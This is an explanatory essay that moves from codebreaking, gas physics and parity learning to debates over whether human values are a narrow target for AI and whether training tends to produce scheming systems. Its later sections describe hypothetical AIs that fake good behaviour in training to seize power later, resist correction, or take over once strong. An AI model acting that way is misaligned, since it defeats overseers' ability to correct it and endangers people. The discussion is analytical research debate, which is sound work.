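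They can do so because the encrypted text keeps the patterns of the language. The Arab scholar Al-Kindi explained around 850 how to use the fact that some letters are more common than others. In a message of 200 letters, counting them is usually enough to sort the alphabet into four groups by frequency, with 2, 9, 9 and 6 letters. If every letter is in its proper group, only 2! × 9! × 9! × 6! keys remain, or about 2 × 10^14, so the codebreaker has ruled out all but one key in two trillion without trying any.

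A partly correct key also gives partly readable text. If a codebreaker has everything right except that K and L are swapped, the weasel line comes out as

METHINLS IT IS KILE A WEASEK.

This is clearly close, and the errors show what to fix. A computer can start from any key, swap two letters at a time and keep the swaps that make the text look more like English. There are only 325 possible swaps at each step, and no key is more than 25 swaps from the right one. The search sometimes gets stuck and has to restart from another key, but it never needs to examine more than a tiny fraction of the keys.

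DES mixes the key into the message so thoroughly that changing one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the result. A key with 55 of its 56 bits right therefore produces text as garbled as the text from a random key. Someone guessing keys can't tell when a guess is close, as on the flat golf course in the protein problem. Cryptographers knew of attacks that were faster in theory, but the best needed trillions of blocks of text in both original and encrypted form.

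In February 1998 distributed.net, a network of volunteers' computers, used guessing to find the key to a DES message that the company RSA had set as a challenge. The volunteers had tried 63.7 quadrillion of the 72.1 quadrillion possible keys, or 88%, in about 40 days (McNett, 1998, *The secret message is*). They were unlucky, since a search like this needs half the keys on average.

That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, solved the next challenge in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. It tried 88 billion keys a second and had covered about a quarter of them when it found the right one. In January 1999 EFF and a worldwide team of helpers reached 240 billion keys a second and found the key in less than a day, according to EFF (1999). The search was blind, as the tiny-target argument assumes, but DES fell because computers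 had become fast enough to search that many keys.

The remedy was a longer key. Suppose an attacker could try 10^18 keys a second, which would take about 11 million of EFF's machines:

| Cipher | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| DES | 2^56 | 0.07 seconds |
| Simple substitution | 2^88 | 13 years |
| Modern cipher with a 128-bit key | 2^128 | 11 trillion years |

The last figure is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. The middle figure doesn't matter in practice, because people can break a substitution cipher without trying every key.

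### Security lasts until someone finds structure

For nearly all ciphers in use, nobody has proved that guessing the key is the best attack. Cryptographers rely on these ciphers because many clever people have tried and failed to find a better attack, though sometimes someone does find one.

In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, a method meant to withstand quantum computers that lets two people agree on a secret key over a public line. Each person takes a secret route through a huge network of mathematical objects called elliptic curves and announces the curve where the route ends. General attacks on the scheme took exponentially long. On 5 July 2022 a version called SIKE advanced to the fourth round of the US government's search for new encryption standards.

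Before the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* reports that the attack took an hour on a single processor core, against a version that was supposed to be about as secure as a cipher with a 128-bit key. In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023), they cut the time to about ten minutes.

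To arrive at the same secret, the two people must also announce where their routes send certain points of the starting curve. This extra information was the weakness, because Castryck and Decru used it to build a test for partial guesses. Their original program guessed the first few steps of a route, checked them and moved on to the next few, much as the letter-locking monkey does. The number of possible keys had not changed, so a calculation based on that number would not have revealed the weakness.

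Old ciphers, which clerks had to apply by hand, usually leave many more traces of the original language. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes how Carter Church, an engineer who knew little about codebreaking, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decrypt an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

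Church thinks AI mainly contributes persistence, since the traditional methods work but take a lot of time. Persistence helps only when a codebreaker can tell a good partial solution from a bad one, so these successes are not evidence that AI can guess 128-bit keys. An AI system might still find a structural flaw like the one in SIDH. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data. A very short message can be impossible to solve with certainty. Even a simple substitution cipher in English needs about 28 letters before only one key is likely to give sensible text.

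### A gas that stays spread out

Physics offers a case where the argument needs no secrecy and no designer. The air in a box never gathers in one half of it. Suppose the box contains 100 molecules, and each is equally likely to be in either half, regardless of where the others are. The chance that all of them are in the left half at a given moment is

(1/2)^100 ≈ 8 × 10^−31.

Air molecules move at roughly 500 metres a second, so one could cross a 10-centimetre box 5,000 times a second. Even if the gas rearranged itself completely that often, the average wait would be about 8 × 10^18 years, over 500 million times the age of the universe. With only 10 molecules, it would happen about five times a second. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, so the wait would be too long to be worth calculating.

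The equal weighting in this calculation comes from physics, not ignorance. A molecule has the same energy in either half, and in a thin gas the molecules barely affect one another, so nothing holds them on one side. Suppose many identical boxes have molecules with different positions and velocities. Their arrangements together fill some volume in the space of all possible arrangements. As the molecules move, this volume can stretch and fold but never shrink, a result known as Liouville's theorem. The motion therefore can't carry most arrangements into the tiny region where all the molecules are on the left. The laws of motion also give a reason to count certain regions as equal in size, which Bertrand's problem about chords lacked.

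Experiments support the weighting too. It predicts that the number of molecules on the left will usually stay within about five of 50. Similar small fluctuations in the density of air scatter sunlight and make the sky blue. The measured strength of the scattered light agrees with the prediction.

Exceptions are possible in theory. If a gas has just spread out from the left half, and someone exactly reverses every molecule's velocity, the gas will retrace its path and gather there again. But such arrangements are extremely rare, and a slight disturbance would keep the gas from gathering.

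A change in the forces matters much more. When steam at ordinary pressure condenses, the water takes up about one part in 1,700 of the space the steam filled. If we counted positions alone, the chance of finding 100 molecules together in a given region that small would be about 1 in 10^323, and we would wrongly predict that steam never condenses. Steam condenses because water molecules attract one another and give off heat as they come together. Equal weighting still applies, but to the water and its surroundings combined. The heat gives the surroundings more new arrangements than the water loses.

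### A lamp with hidden wiring

Parity functions, which were almost too hard for random programs, can also be too hard for neural networks to learn. A parity function works like a lamp with n switches. Hidden wires connect some of the switches to the lamp, which lights when an odd number of the connected switches are on. There are 2^n possible wirings, and the task is to find the right one from examples of switch settings and whether the lamp lit.

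With three switches there are eight wirings. Suppose switches 1 and 3 are the connected ones. The table compares the lamp with two wrong guesses, writing 1 for on and 0 for off:

| Switches | Lamp (1 and 3) | Guess: only 1 | Guess: all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
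| 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each guess gets two of the three switches right but predicts the lamp correctly in only four of the eight rows, the same score as every other wrong guess. Average scores therefore don't show which wrong guesses are close, just as testing a wrong DES key doesn't show how close it is to the right one.

Algebra does much better. Let s1, s2 and s3 be 1 for connected switches and 0 for the others, and use arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Three rows of the table are enough:

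- 110 lights the lamp, so s1 + s2 = 1.
- 011 lights the lamp, so s2 + s3 = 1.
- 111 leaves it dark, so s1 + s2 + s3 = 0.

Adding the first equation to the third gives s3 = 1. The second then gives s2 = 0, and the first gives s1 = 1. Each example halved the number of possible wirings, from eight to four to two to one.

This method is Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 possible wirings, but about 102 random examples are enough, on average, to identify the right one. The calculation takes on the order of a million steps.

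### Why gradient descent gets almost no signal

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on randomly chosen parities. Accuracy fell as they added inputs, and at around 30 inputs the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. The networks were large enough to represent every parity, but training didn't find the right parameters.

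The paper also proves why. Gradient descent relies on the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the error would change with each parameter. Keep the network fixed and let the hidden parity range over all 2^n possibilities. The average squared distance between the gradient for one parity and the average gradient for all of them is at most

G²/2^n,

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. For 100 inputs, the typical difference is therefore no more than about 10^−15 times G, roughly the size of the rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic. The gradient is almost the same whichever parity is correct, and following it tells the network almost nothing about which one to learn. The bound applies to any design of network, so more layers or neurons don't remove the problem.

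Gaussian elimination falls outside the theorem because it uses each example as an exact constraint, while the theorem's gradient is an average over all inputs. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, averages can miss constraints that individual examples contain. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also works from individual examples, so the theorem doesn't rule out every version of it. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Researchers have designed networks and starting parameters that make SGD carry out Gaussian elimination, though they would be impractical for ordinary work.

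How hard a function is to learn also depends on the learning method, not just on the number of candidates. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, studied a single parity chosen in advance, such as the parity of all the inputs. They proved that a standard network with one hidden layer, trained by a slightly noisy form of gradient descent, still fails to learn it unless the network's size or the number of training steps is exponential in the number of inputs that matter. Yet Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a different kind of network, which reads its inputs one at a time, can learn the parity of all of them. A program that always outputs the right function succeeds immediately. This dependence on method is what the no-free-lunch theorems would lead one to expect, and it means that a target fraction of one in 2^n can't establish difficulty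 by itself, because it describes only the target.

The pairing can be poor even when the landscape has no false peaks. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied a simplified relative of neural networks. From any imperfect setting of its parameters, some route leads to a lower error without ever going uphill, but parity is still hard for gradient descent to learn. Extremely flat regions seem to be the cause. Near a half-learned parity of n inputs, a small move of size ε reduces the error by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as ε^(n/2). With 30 inputs and a move of 0.1, that is on the order of 10^−15. Furman and colleagues infer that the tasks deep learning succeeds at must share some property that parity lacks.

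Partial feedback changes the outcome, as it did for the digital organisms in Avida. Suppose the lamp depends on switches 1, 4, 6 and 7 out of 30, and the training data also include the parity of 1 and 4 and the parity of 6 and 7. Each extra label depends on one of only 435 possible pairs, compared with a billion possible wirings for the lamp. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, can learn a parity in a single update when given such labels. However, someone who already knows the wiring has to supply them.

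Parities of only a few inputs are easier even without such help, since there are only 4,060 ways to connect three switches out of 30. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes earlier work by Boaz Barak and colleagues, who found that gradient descent can gradually give more weight to the inputs that matter during a long period when the network's measured performance hardly changes. Someone watching only the performance might conclude that the search was random and give up too soon.

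### One wrong label

Gaussian elimination can fail if even one label is wrong, because it treats every example as correct. Suppose someone wrongly records in the third example above that 111 lights the lamp. The same steps now give s3 = 0, s2 = 1 and s1 = 0, which is wrong for all three switches. If 10% of labels are wrong, the chance that 100 examples are all correct is about 1 in 38,000.

Extra examples still contain enough information to identify the wiring, since the right one will agree with about 90% of them and every wrong one with about half, but the right one is hard to find. The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, which *From Approximation to Emergence* describes, is faster than trying every wiring, but its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of n. Some cryptographers have designed encryption schemes that are secure only if noisy parities are hard to learn.

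## Whether human values are a narrow target for AI

*Complexity of value*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains a fear about advanced AI by comparing human values to a phone number, which is useless if one of its ten digits is wrong. On this view, no short list of rules captures what people value, and an AI system that got nearly all of it right could still produce a future that most people would find unacceptable.

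Some researchers conclude that acceptable goals are a tiny target and that AI developers will probably miss it. This conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence: a highly intelligent system could have bad goals, acceptable goals are a small fraction of the possible ones, and training will therefore miss them.

### From possible minds to likely ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for the first claim in 2008 in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. He asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, on which the human species fits into one tiny dot. Minds that can be described in up to a trillion bits have about 2^1,000,000,000,000 possible descriptions. Yudkowsky wrote that a claim about every such mind has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one has some property has that many chances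 to be true. He concluded that people should resist generalising about all minds.

The number of possible minds adds little to this argument. The claim that all multiples of four are even has infinitely many chances to be false, yet it is true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same argument with 2^1,000,000,000 minds, and a LessWrong page that Gyges quotes makes it with 2^1,000,000. The argument applies equally to good and bad minds. Arbital notes that if most designs have some unwelcome property, we can perhaps find an unusual design without it.

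In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future whose guiding goals don't inherit human morality in detail will "contain almost nothing of worth". One of his examples is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, and so replays a single perfect experience until the end of time. He thought the vast majority of possible goal-driven agents would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best option they had found. Another example is a mind that wants the feeling of having made a discovery but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything. He claimed that more than one kind of mistake would be fatal on its own, but not that every mistake would be.

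In a 2013 post that Gyges quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with a randomly generated goal would do nothing we find worthwhile. That is probably right, but it matters only if someone generates an AI's goals at random, which nobody plans to do.

The third claim is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. They are more guarded in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement. There they call caring about people in the right way a narrow target, but they don't think it is impossible to hit. They expect developers to miss it by rushing to build superintelligence, and they think a near miss would probably be catastrophic.

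### Taking aim

The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a review of the book that most of the directions someone could fire a gun in would miss the target, but that this is little reason to expect a person who is aiming to miss. The Moon covers about one part in 200,000 of the whole sky, but it is easy to point a telescope at it.

Gyges calls the book's argument a new form of the creationist one. The closest thing to drawing a mind at random would be a large untrained neural network, which produces only noise. Developers start from existing systems, change them in fairly small steps and train them on data that mostly comes from people. Gyges thinks it would be hard to build an intelligent system that had not absorbed a lot about human values, because developers would have to leave all language out of the training data. Gyges accepts that some goals concerning humans are bad for humans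 and that careless developers could cause a disaster, but rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers failure from the size of the space alone. But Gyges goes too far in treating that inference as the whole case for expecting failure. Part of Gyges's evidence is the phrase "vanishingly unlikely", which Gyges says makes sense only if one imagines a random draw. But people also use it about things they are very confident won't happen, for whatever reason.

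Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an argument that does not rely on counting. Training for success tends to produce a mind with many internal drives that happen to balance out to good behaviour in training. As the AI becomes more capable, it gains options that training did not cover, and the balance fails. Bensinger compares the AI to a general whose army grows by one soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, testing the general while he is too weak to stage a coup gives little evidence of what he will do once he can.

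This argument depends on how training generalises, which researchers can study. MacAskill, who puts the risk from AI at 1–10%, replied that the argument doesn't justify such extreme confidence. Bensinger had said that present alignment work is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that alignment work will remain insufficient, even with help from roughly human-level AI systems and extra time to use them.

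*Against Muddling Through*, a sequence of blog posts defending the book's outlook, responds to the gun comparison. It argues that if the target is somewhere beyond the Moon and MacAskill is aiming a musket at it, we can be confident that he will miss. To align an AI, the sequence says, developers could write out human values formally, which philosophers have failed to do for thousands of years. Or they could motivate the AI to work out what people value and act on it, but they have no training target that reliably produces this motive. Imitating human behaviour is not a suitable target, because behaviour comes from a muddle of inconsistent drives.

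The sequence also argues that nearly every task rewards an AI for being better at solving problems, so training on different tasks consistently pushes it towards competence, but there is no similarly general push towards kindness. If developers split their effort equally between the two, the author would expect much faster progress on competence.

These arguments are better than the one from fractions because they concern the method of aiming. The point about competence is about the landscape and would hold even if kind goals were common. But a claim that the target is too far away needs a measure of distance, just as a claim that it is too small needs a measure of size. The sequence uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is measured in bits.

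### How many bits the goal needs

Simplicity bias helps neural networks learn addition because addition has a short description. If human values have no short description, as the Alignment Forum entry maintains, the same bias makes them harder to learn. If a measure halves a goal's weight for every extra bit of description, a goal that needs a million more bits than another gets 1/2^1,000,000 as much weight.

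However, complexity alone doesn't make something hard to learn. English, with its vocabulary, idioms and irregular verbs, has no short description either, but language models learn it because their training text contains the information. So the difficulty of aiming an AI at human values depends on how many bits developers still have to supply once it has learned what it can from its data.

Nobody knows how many bits human values require. The human genome gives a rough ceiling for the part that people inherit, since it has about 3.1 billion letters, or 6.2 billion bits. The rest comes from experience and culture. The table uses round, assumed quantities to compare this with what developers might provide:

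| Source of information | Assumed quantity | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each | 30 trillion |
| People choosing the better of two answers | 1 million choices at 1 bit each | 1 million |
| Written principles | 20,000 words at 6 bits each | 120,000 |

The text contains almost 5,000 times as much information as the genome, although most of it has nothing to do with values. The choices and principles together contain less than a five-thousandth as much as the genome, so they couldn't specify a goal as complex as the genome from scratch. But they may only need to pick out a concept the AI has already learned from text, and picking one out of a million takes only 20 bits.

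Yudkowsky and Soares also concede in the supplement that developers don't need to list and weight every human desire, because they could in principle give an AI the goal of doing what people mean. The whole problem is therefore no harder than giving an AI that goal. They still expect this to be beyond present methods, partly because an AI could interpret both "people" and "what they mean" in many ways.

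Twenty bits are enough only if they distinguish the right concept from its close rivals. Suppose the people comparing an AI's answers usually prefer the honest one, but a flattering falsehood sometimes fools them. When they pick the honest answer, it is also the one they approve of, so their choice doesn't show whether the AI should pursue honesty or approval. The only choices that separate the two are those where they were fooled, and these favour approval. A million more such choices would add evidence for the wrong concept, while a few from someone who can spot the falsehoods would help.

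Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, proved a general limit of this kind. Suppose there are M possible targets. An action that suits the true target has a loss of at most ε, and an action that suits any other has a loss of at least ε + Δ. If human feedback can convey at most C bits about which target is the true one, the average loss is at least

(ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1)/log2 M),

or zero if that comes out negative. With 2^100 possible targets and 49 bits of feedback, the loss is at least half of ε + Δ. Extra labels don't help unless they raise C, which depends on how much people can judge and express.

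The proof assumes that the true target is equally likely to be any of the M targets and that public information gives no clue about which one it is. These are fair assumptions for a worst case, but human writing contains many clues. If text had already narrowed the 2^100 targets to 2^40, the same 49 bits of feedback would reduce the lower limit to zero. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), which also analyses the worst case, finds that nobody can guarantee efficient alignment across all tasks and advises developers to choose carefully which values to instil. Like the proof that protein folding is NP-hard, this result does not establish how hard the problem is in the cases people care about.

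### Which values count

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the narrow-target claim fails on every plausible reading of "human values". If the phrase means the aims that individuals pursue, such as wealth, status and happiness for themselves and their families, there is no common target to miss, because people don't share a single set of aims. If it means the rules that let people live together, such as the bans on murder and theft, people do share them, but many different civilisations could arrive at them, so the target isn't extremely narrow. If it means the tastes and customs of particular cultures, losing those wouldn't obviously be a catastrophe.

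One commenter replied that an AI could have a rule against murder that doesn't protect us, just as ours have never protected animals. Barnett answered that the cases differ because AI systems will learn from human data and work within human institutions. He also pointed out that many people find it natural to care about animals, while hardly anyone cares about maximising paperclips. He claimed only that the target isn't extremely narrow, not that AI systems are sure to hit it.

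His first reading doesn't quite fit the supplement, where the target is an AI that cares about free people getting what they want. That goal can be coherent even if people want different things. His second reading is more damaging, because people might still be able to live with a future in which AI systems merely obey basic laws, even though it would fall well short of everything they value.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that existing approaches treat human values as universal, which hides the choice of whose values a system should follow. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values don't define one fixed target. It separates choosing a target from finding out what people want, and adds that the target can change over time. These arguments don't settle how narrow the target is. It is larger than it looks if any of several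 versions of human values would be acceptable, but there may be no target at all if an AI has to satisfy everyone completely.

### What a near miss costs

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that an AI with slightly human values would give people a slightly good future. They imagine an AI that spends a billionth of the universe's resources on giving free people what they want. It might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. They offer these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions.

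The examples show that a phrase has many bad interpretations, but not that a trained AI would choose one. A system that understands human writing could recognise most of them as misreadings. The more serious problem is that a powerful AI looks for whatever scores highest by its own standards, so its search may favour options that those standards wrongly rate highly.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied this question mathematically. In their simplest model, people give each possible state of the world a value from 0 to 1. Training has matched the AI's values to the human ones in all but a small fraction of states, and the AI steers the world towards the states it values most. Cross and colleagues call the AI's values catastrophic if, as its power grows without limit, the outcome always approaches the worst state by human standards.

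Their example is a railway junction with two switches:

| Outcome | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four outcomes but still causes a crash. Cross and colleagues proved that whenever people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong value can be enough to cause a catastrophe. With 20 switches there are about a million states, so an AI could agree with people about 99.9999% of them and still cause the worst one. If people regard k states as perfect, a catastrophe requires errors in at least k + 1 states, because the AI must undervalue all the perfect ones and overvalue the worst. In a second model, with a continuous range of states, catastrophic values can pass the test however strict it is.

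These theorems show that some small errors are catastrophic, but not that most are. Suppose we pick one of the four railway outcomes at random and replace its value with a random number from 0 to 1. The AI then prefers the crash only if we picked the crash and gave it a value above 0.9, and the chance of that is 1 in 40.

The odds get much worse when there are many states. Suppose there are a million, with human values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and an AI shares those values except for 1% of the states, to which it gives random values from 0 to 1. About 1,000 of its mistaken values are above 0.9, so the state it rates highest is almost certainly a mistake. On average, people would value that state at only 0.45. If nearly all the states were worthless to people, the AI's top choice would almost certainly be worthless too. The rarity of good outcomes does matter here, because an AI searching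 for the state it rates highest tends to select one it has overrated.

Cross and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how hard an AI optimises. One such design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top portion of its options instead of taking the best. In the example with a million states, an AI that picked from its top tenth would hit a mistaken value about 2% of the time, and people would value the result at about 0.85 on average. But this AI is also less useful. If only one plan in a million would cure a disease, an AI picking at random from its top tenth would almost never choose it.

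### Knowing what people value and caring about it

An AI can learn what people value without adopting those values, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest, so the trillions of bits in human text don't settle what it will want. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that the text still makes a difference, because AI systems learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes, yet people use contraception. Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't have produced a direct desire for genetic success, since until recently nobody had the concept.

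*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls stories of superintelligent paperclip makers highly unrealistic, because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. But the 2008 argument requires only that intelligence does not guarantee human values. The paper traces values to what keeps an organism viable, and an AI whose values served its own survival would not necessarily care about our survival.

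Carlsmith accepts that almost-right values would probably produce a nearly worthless future if an AI with long-term goals pursued them with extreme force, but he disputes that developers need to build such an AI. Yudkowsky distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, which we could trust to run the future without ever accepting correction, from a "corrigible" one, which has imperfect values but still doesn't take over. Carlsmith favours something close to the second, an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Its motives could be quite alien, as long as it behaves safely in the situations it actually faces. Similarly, image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make.

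Carlsmith also questions the book's reasons for expecting an AI to want power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of an AI's many preferences is likely to be open-ended, so that more resources always help satisfy it. If an AI had 500 independent preferences and each had a 1% chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be over 99%. He replies that one such preference gives the AI some reason to take over but doesn't settle whether it will try. Its other motives and the risk of failure may count against trying, unless the AI is already so powerful that it would risk or give up almost nothing by taking over.

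Researchers disagree about how hard it is to build a corrigible AI, meaning one that is willing to accept correction. The review *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* suggests that corrigibility is nearly within reach and that the largest obstacle is observing how corrigible a system is. Yudkowsky and Soares think that corrigibility interferes with an AI's ability to steer towards its goals, and so will be difficult to maintain as the AI becomes more capable. Carlsmith takes a version of this worry seriously. People will want some AI systems to pursue long-term results, such as making money, while obeying rules such as not breaking the law. The harder a system pursues profit, the more likely it is to find a harmful method that its rules don't cover.

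## Whether most goals that fit training lead to scheming

Developers can correct an AI system that breaks its rules during training. They have a harder problem if the system follows the rules only because it expects to gain power later and use it for some other goal. Researchers call this scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a system that is somewhat more capable than people, pursues goals coherently, understands that it is in training, and learns by the usual methods on varied, long tasks. Carlsmith's most basic reason for concern is that a great many goals would lead an AI to scheme, while few would lead it to behave well for other reasons.

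### Four reasons to collect gold coins

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins in each training task. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of AI that would score well:

| What the AI wants | Why it collects coins |
|---|---|
| Gold coins in the current task | They are what it wants |
| Something that nearly always comes with the coins | It gets the coins along the way |
| Reward in the current task | Coins bring reward |
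| Almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness | A good score helps it gain power later |

An AI of the last kind is a schemer. The counting argument then runs as follows:

1. An AI that isn't scheming scores well only if it has one of a few fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer can score well with any of a very wide range of long-term goals.
3. So, among the possible AIs that score well, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
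4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

This argument is better than the simple claim that good goals are rare, because it takes into account that developers aim at a target. It assumes that training will find an AI that scores well, and counts only the AIs that do.

Step 2 is conditional, because an AI that wants paperclips has a reason to score well only if it knows it is in training, cares about what happens afterwards, and expects good scores to help. The usual argument is that a good score protects the AI's goal, because there is no reason for training to change a system that is already doing well. Carlsmith doubts that this would work reliably, since training keeps adjusting the system and might alter its goal anyway. If scheming is a bad strategy, it doesn't matter how many long-term goals there are, because none of them gives the AI a good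 reason to scheme.

### Why Carlsmith relies on a hazier version

Carlsmith calls the inference from step 3 to step 4 the "strict" counting argument, and he doesn't rely on it. It treats every AI that scores well as an equally likely result of training, although schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which of them gradient descent produces.

Carlsmith compares this to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner. In one version, Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The chance that he ate Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if every cuisine is equally likely. If Bob loves Mexican food, he may well have walked past dozens of Chinese restaurants to get it. Carlsmith thinks the number of restaurants still matters somewhat, partly because a cuisine with more restaurants offers a wider range of quality.

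Even an enormous imbalance might be easy to overcome. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining goals. Then 100 steps are enough to cancel the imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million. Carlsmith made up these numbers to show how much selection a count can leave out. But the halving helps only if something in training distinguishes schemers from other AIs. If both earn exactly the same reward, the reward can't distinguish them, however long training lasts. Something else would have to, such as the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do.

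Carlsmith is moved by the "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up as a schemer and still score well in training, so without a good account of why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters. An AI might also behave well because it wants its developers to get a pay rise, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that idea much weight merely because nobody has ruled it out. That idea requires one peculiar goal, whereas scheming is compatible with a great many.

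Carlsmith calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal". He also suspects that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because the people around him take it seriously. The argument leaves open how much weight is substantial, so the 25% is a judgement rather than a calculation.

### The same reasoning predicts memorisation

Belrose and Pope replied in 2024 with a parody. A network that generalises has to compute fairly specific functions, while a network that memorises its training data can do almost anything on new cases. By the parody's reasoning, there are more ways to memorise, so training should produce a network that memorises. The network that learned addition from 992 examples shows that this conclusion is false. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* adds that larger networks should do worse by this reasoning, since they can represent more bad functions, but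 wider networks usually generalise better. Belrose and Pope make the same objection to the hazy version, because there also seem to be "lots of ways" to memorise.

The parody succeeds against the strict argument. It has the same form, its premises are at least as plausible, and its conclusion is false, so the form isn't valid. It is less effective against the hazy argument, as Carlsmith pointed out in reply. Suppose Bob's town also has 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and he spent a free afternoon playing golf. Guessing that he went to the cinema would have been wrong but reasonable, and his choice of golf is little evidence about where he had dinner. In the same way, it may have been reasonable to worry about memorisation before anyone had tested it. To draw a conclusion about scheming, we need to know which properties training favours in networks that generalise, and whether schemers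 lack them.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference. They think it seems reliable for dice only because people make dice to be fair. A tumbling die can point in any direction but almost never comes to rest on a corner, so giving equal weight to every orientation, rather than to every face, fails. If we divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a 50% chance.

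Carlsmith accepts that the strict principle has problems but asks what should replace it. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, most of us would give any particular resident about a one in 1,000 chance of being the murderer. Forbidding all such reasoning leaves us without an answer here, and Belrose and Pope don't offer another way to get one.

### Whether an AI has a goal that one could swap

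The last part of Belrose and Pope's case concerns what a goal is. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If an AI had a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that pursues the goal, its goal would explain its behaviour. We could then spread our uncertainty evenly over goals but not over behaviours, so the comparison with memorisation would fail and the counting argument could still hold.

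Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces a slot that can hold any goal. Machinery that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one, and it can't take shortcuts that suit a particular task. They expect an AI to learn habits that different situations trigger, and they regard descriptions of its goal as summaries of its behaviour.

They also argue that an explicit objective inside a system doesn't necessarily make the system scheme. They imagine a hospital program that gets many possible surgical plans from a language model, then picks the one that a second program rates as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the hospital program might pick one in which staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It wouldn't pick a plan to blackmail the managers, because the rating program was trained on ordinary medical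 plans and there is no reason for it to rate blackmail especially highly.

The example shows that a strong search for a high score can produce useless behaviour without scheming. But this program only picks from a list, while Carlsmith's estimate is for systems that understand their own situation and pursue goals over long tasks. He replied that people clearly do act on explicit goals, as when someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there. Belrose and Pope answered that they hadn't meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. How separate those goals will be from the rest of the system is a factual question about training.

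### From no evidence to 0.1%

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is "perhaps 0.1% or less". This estimate doesn't follow from the failure of the counting argument, since refuting an argument for a claim doesn't make the claim improbable. An estimate this low requires evidence that training disfavours schemers.

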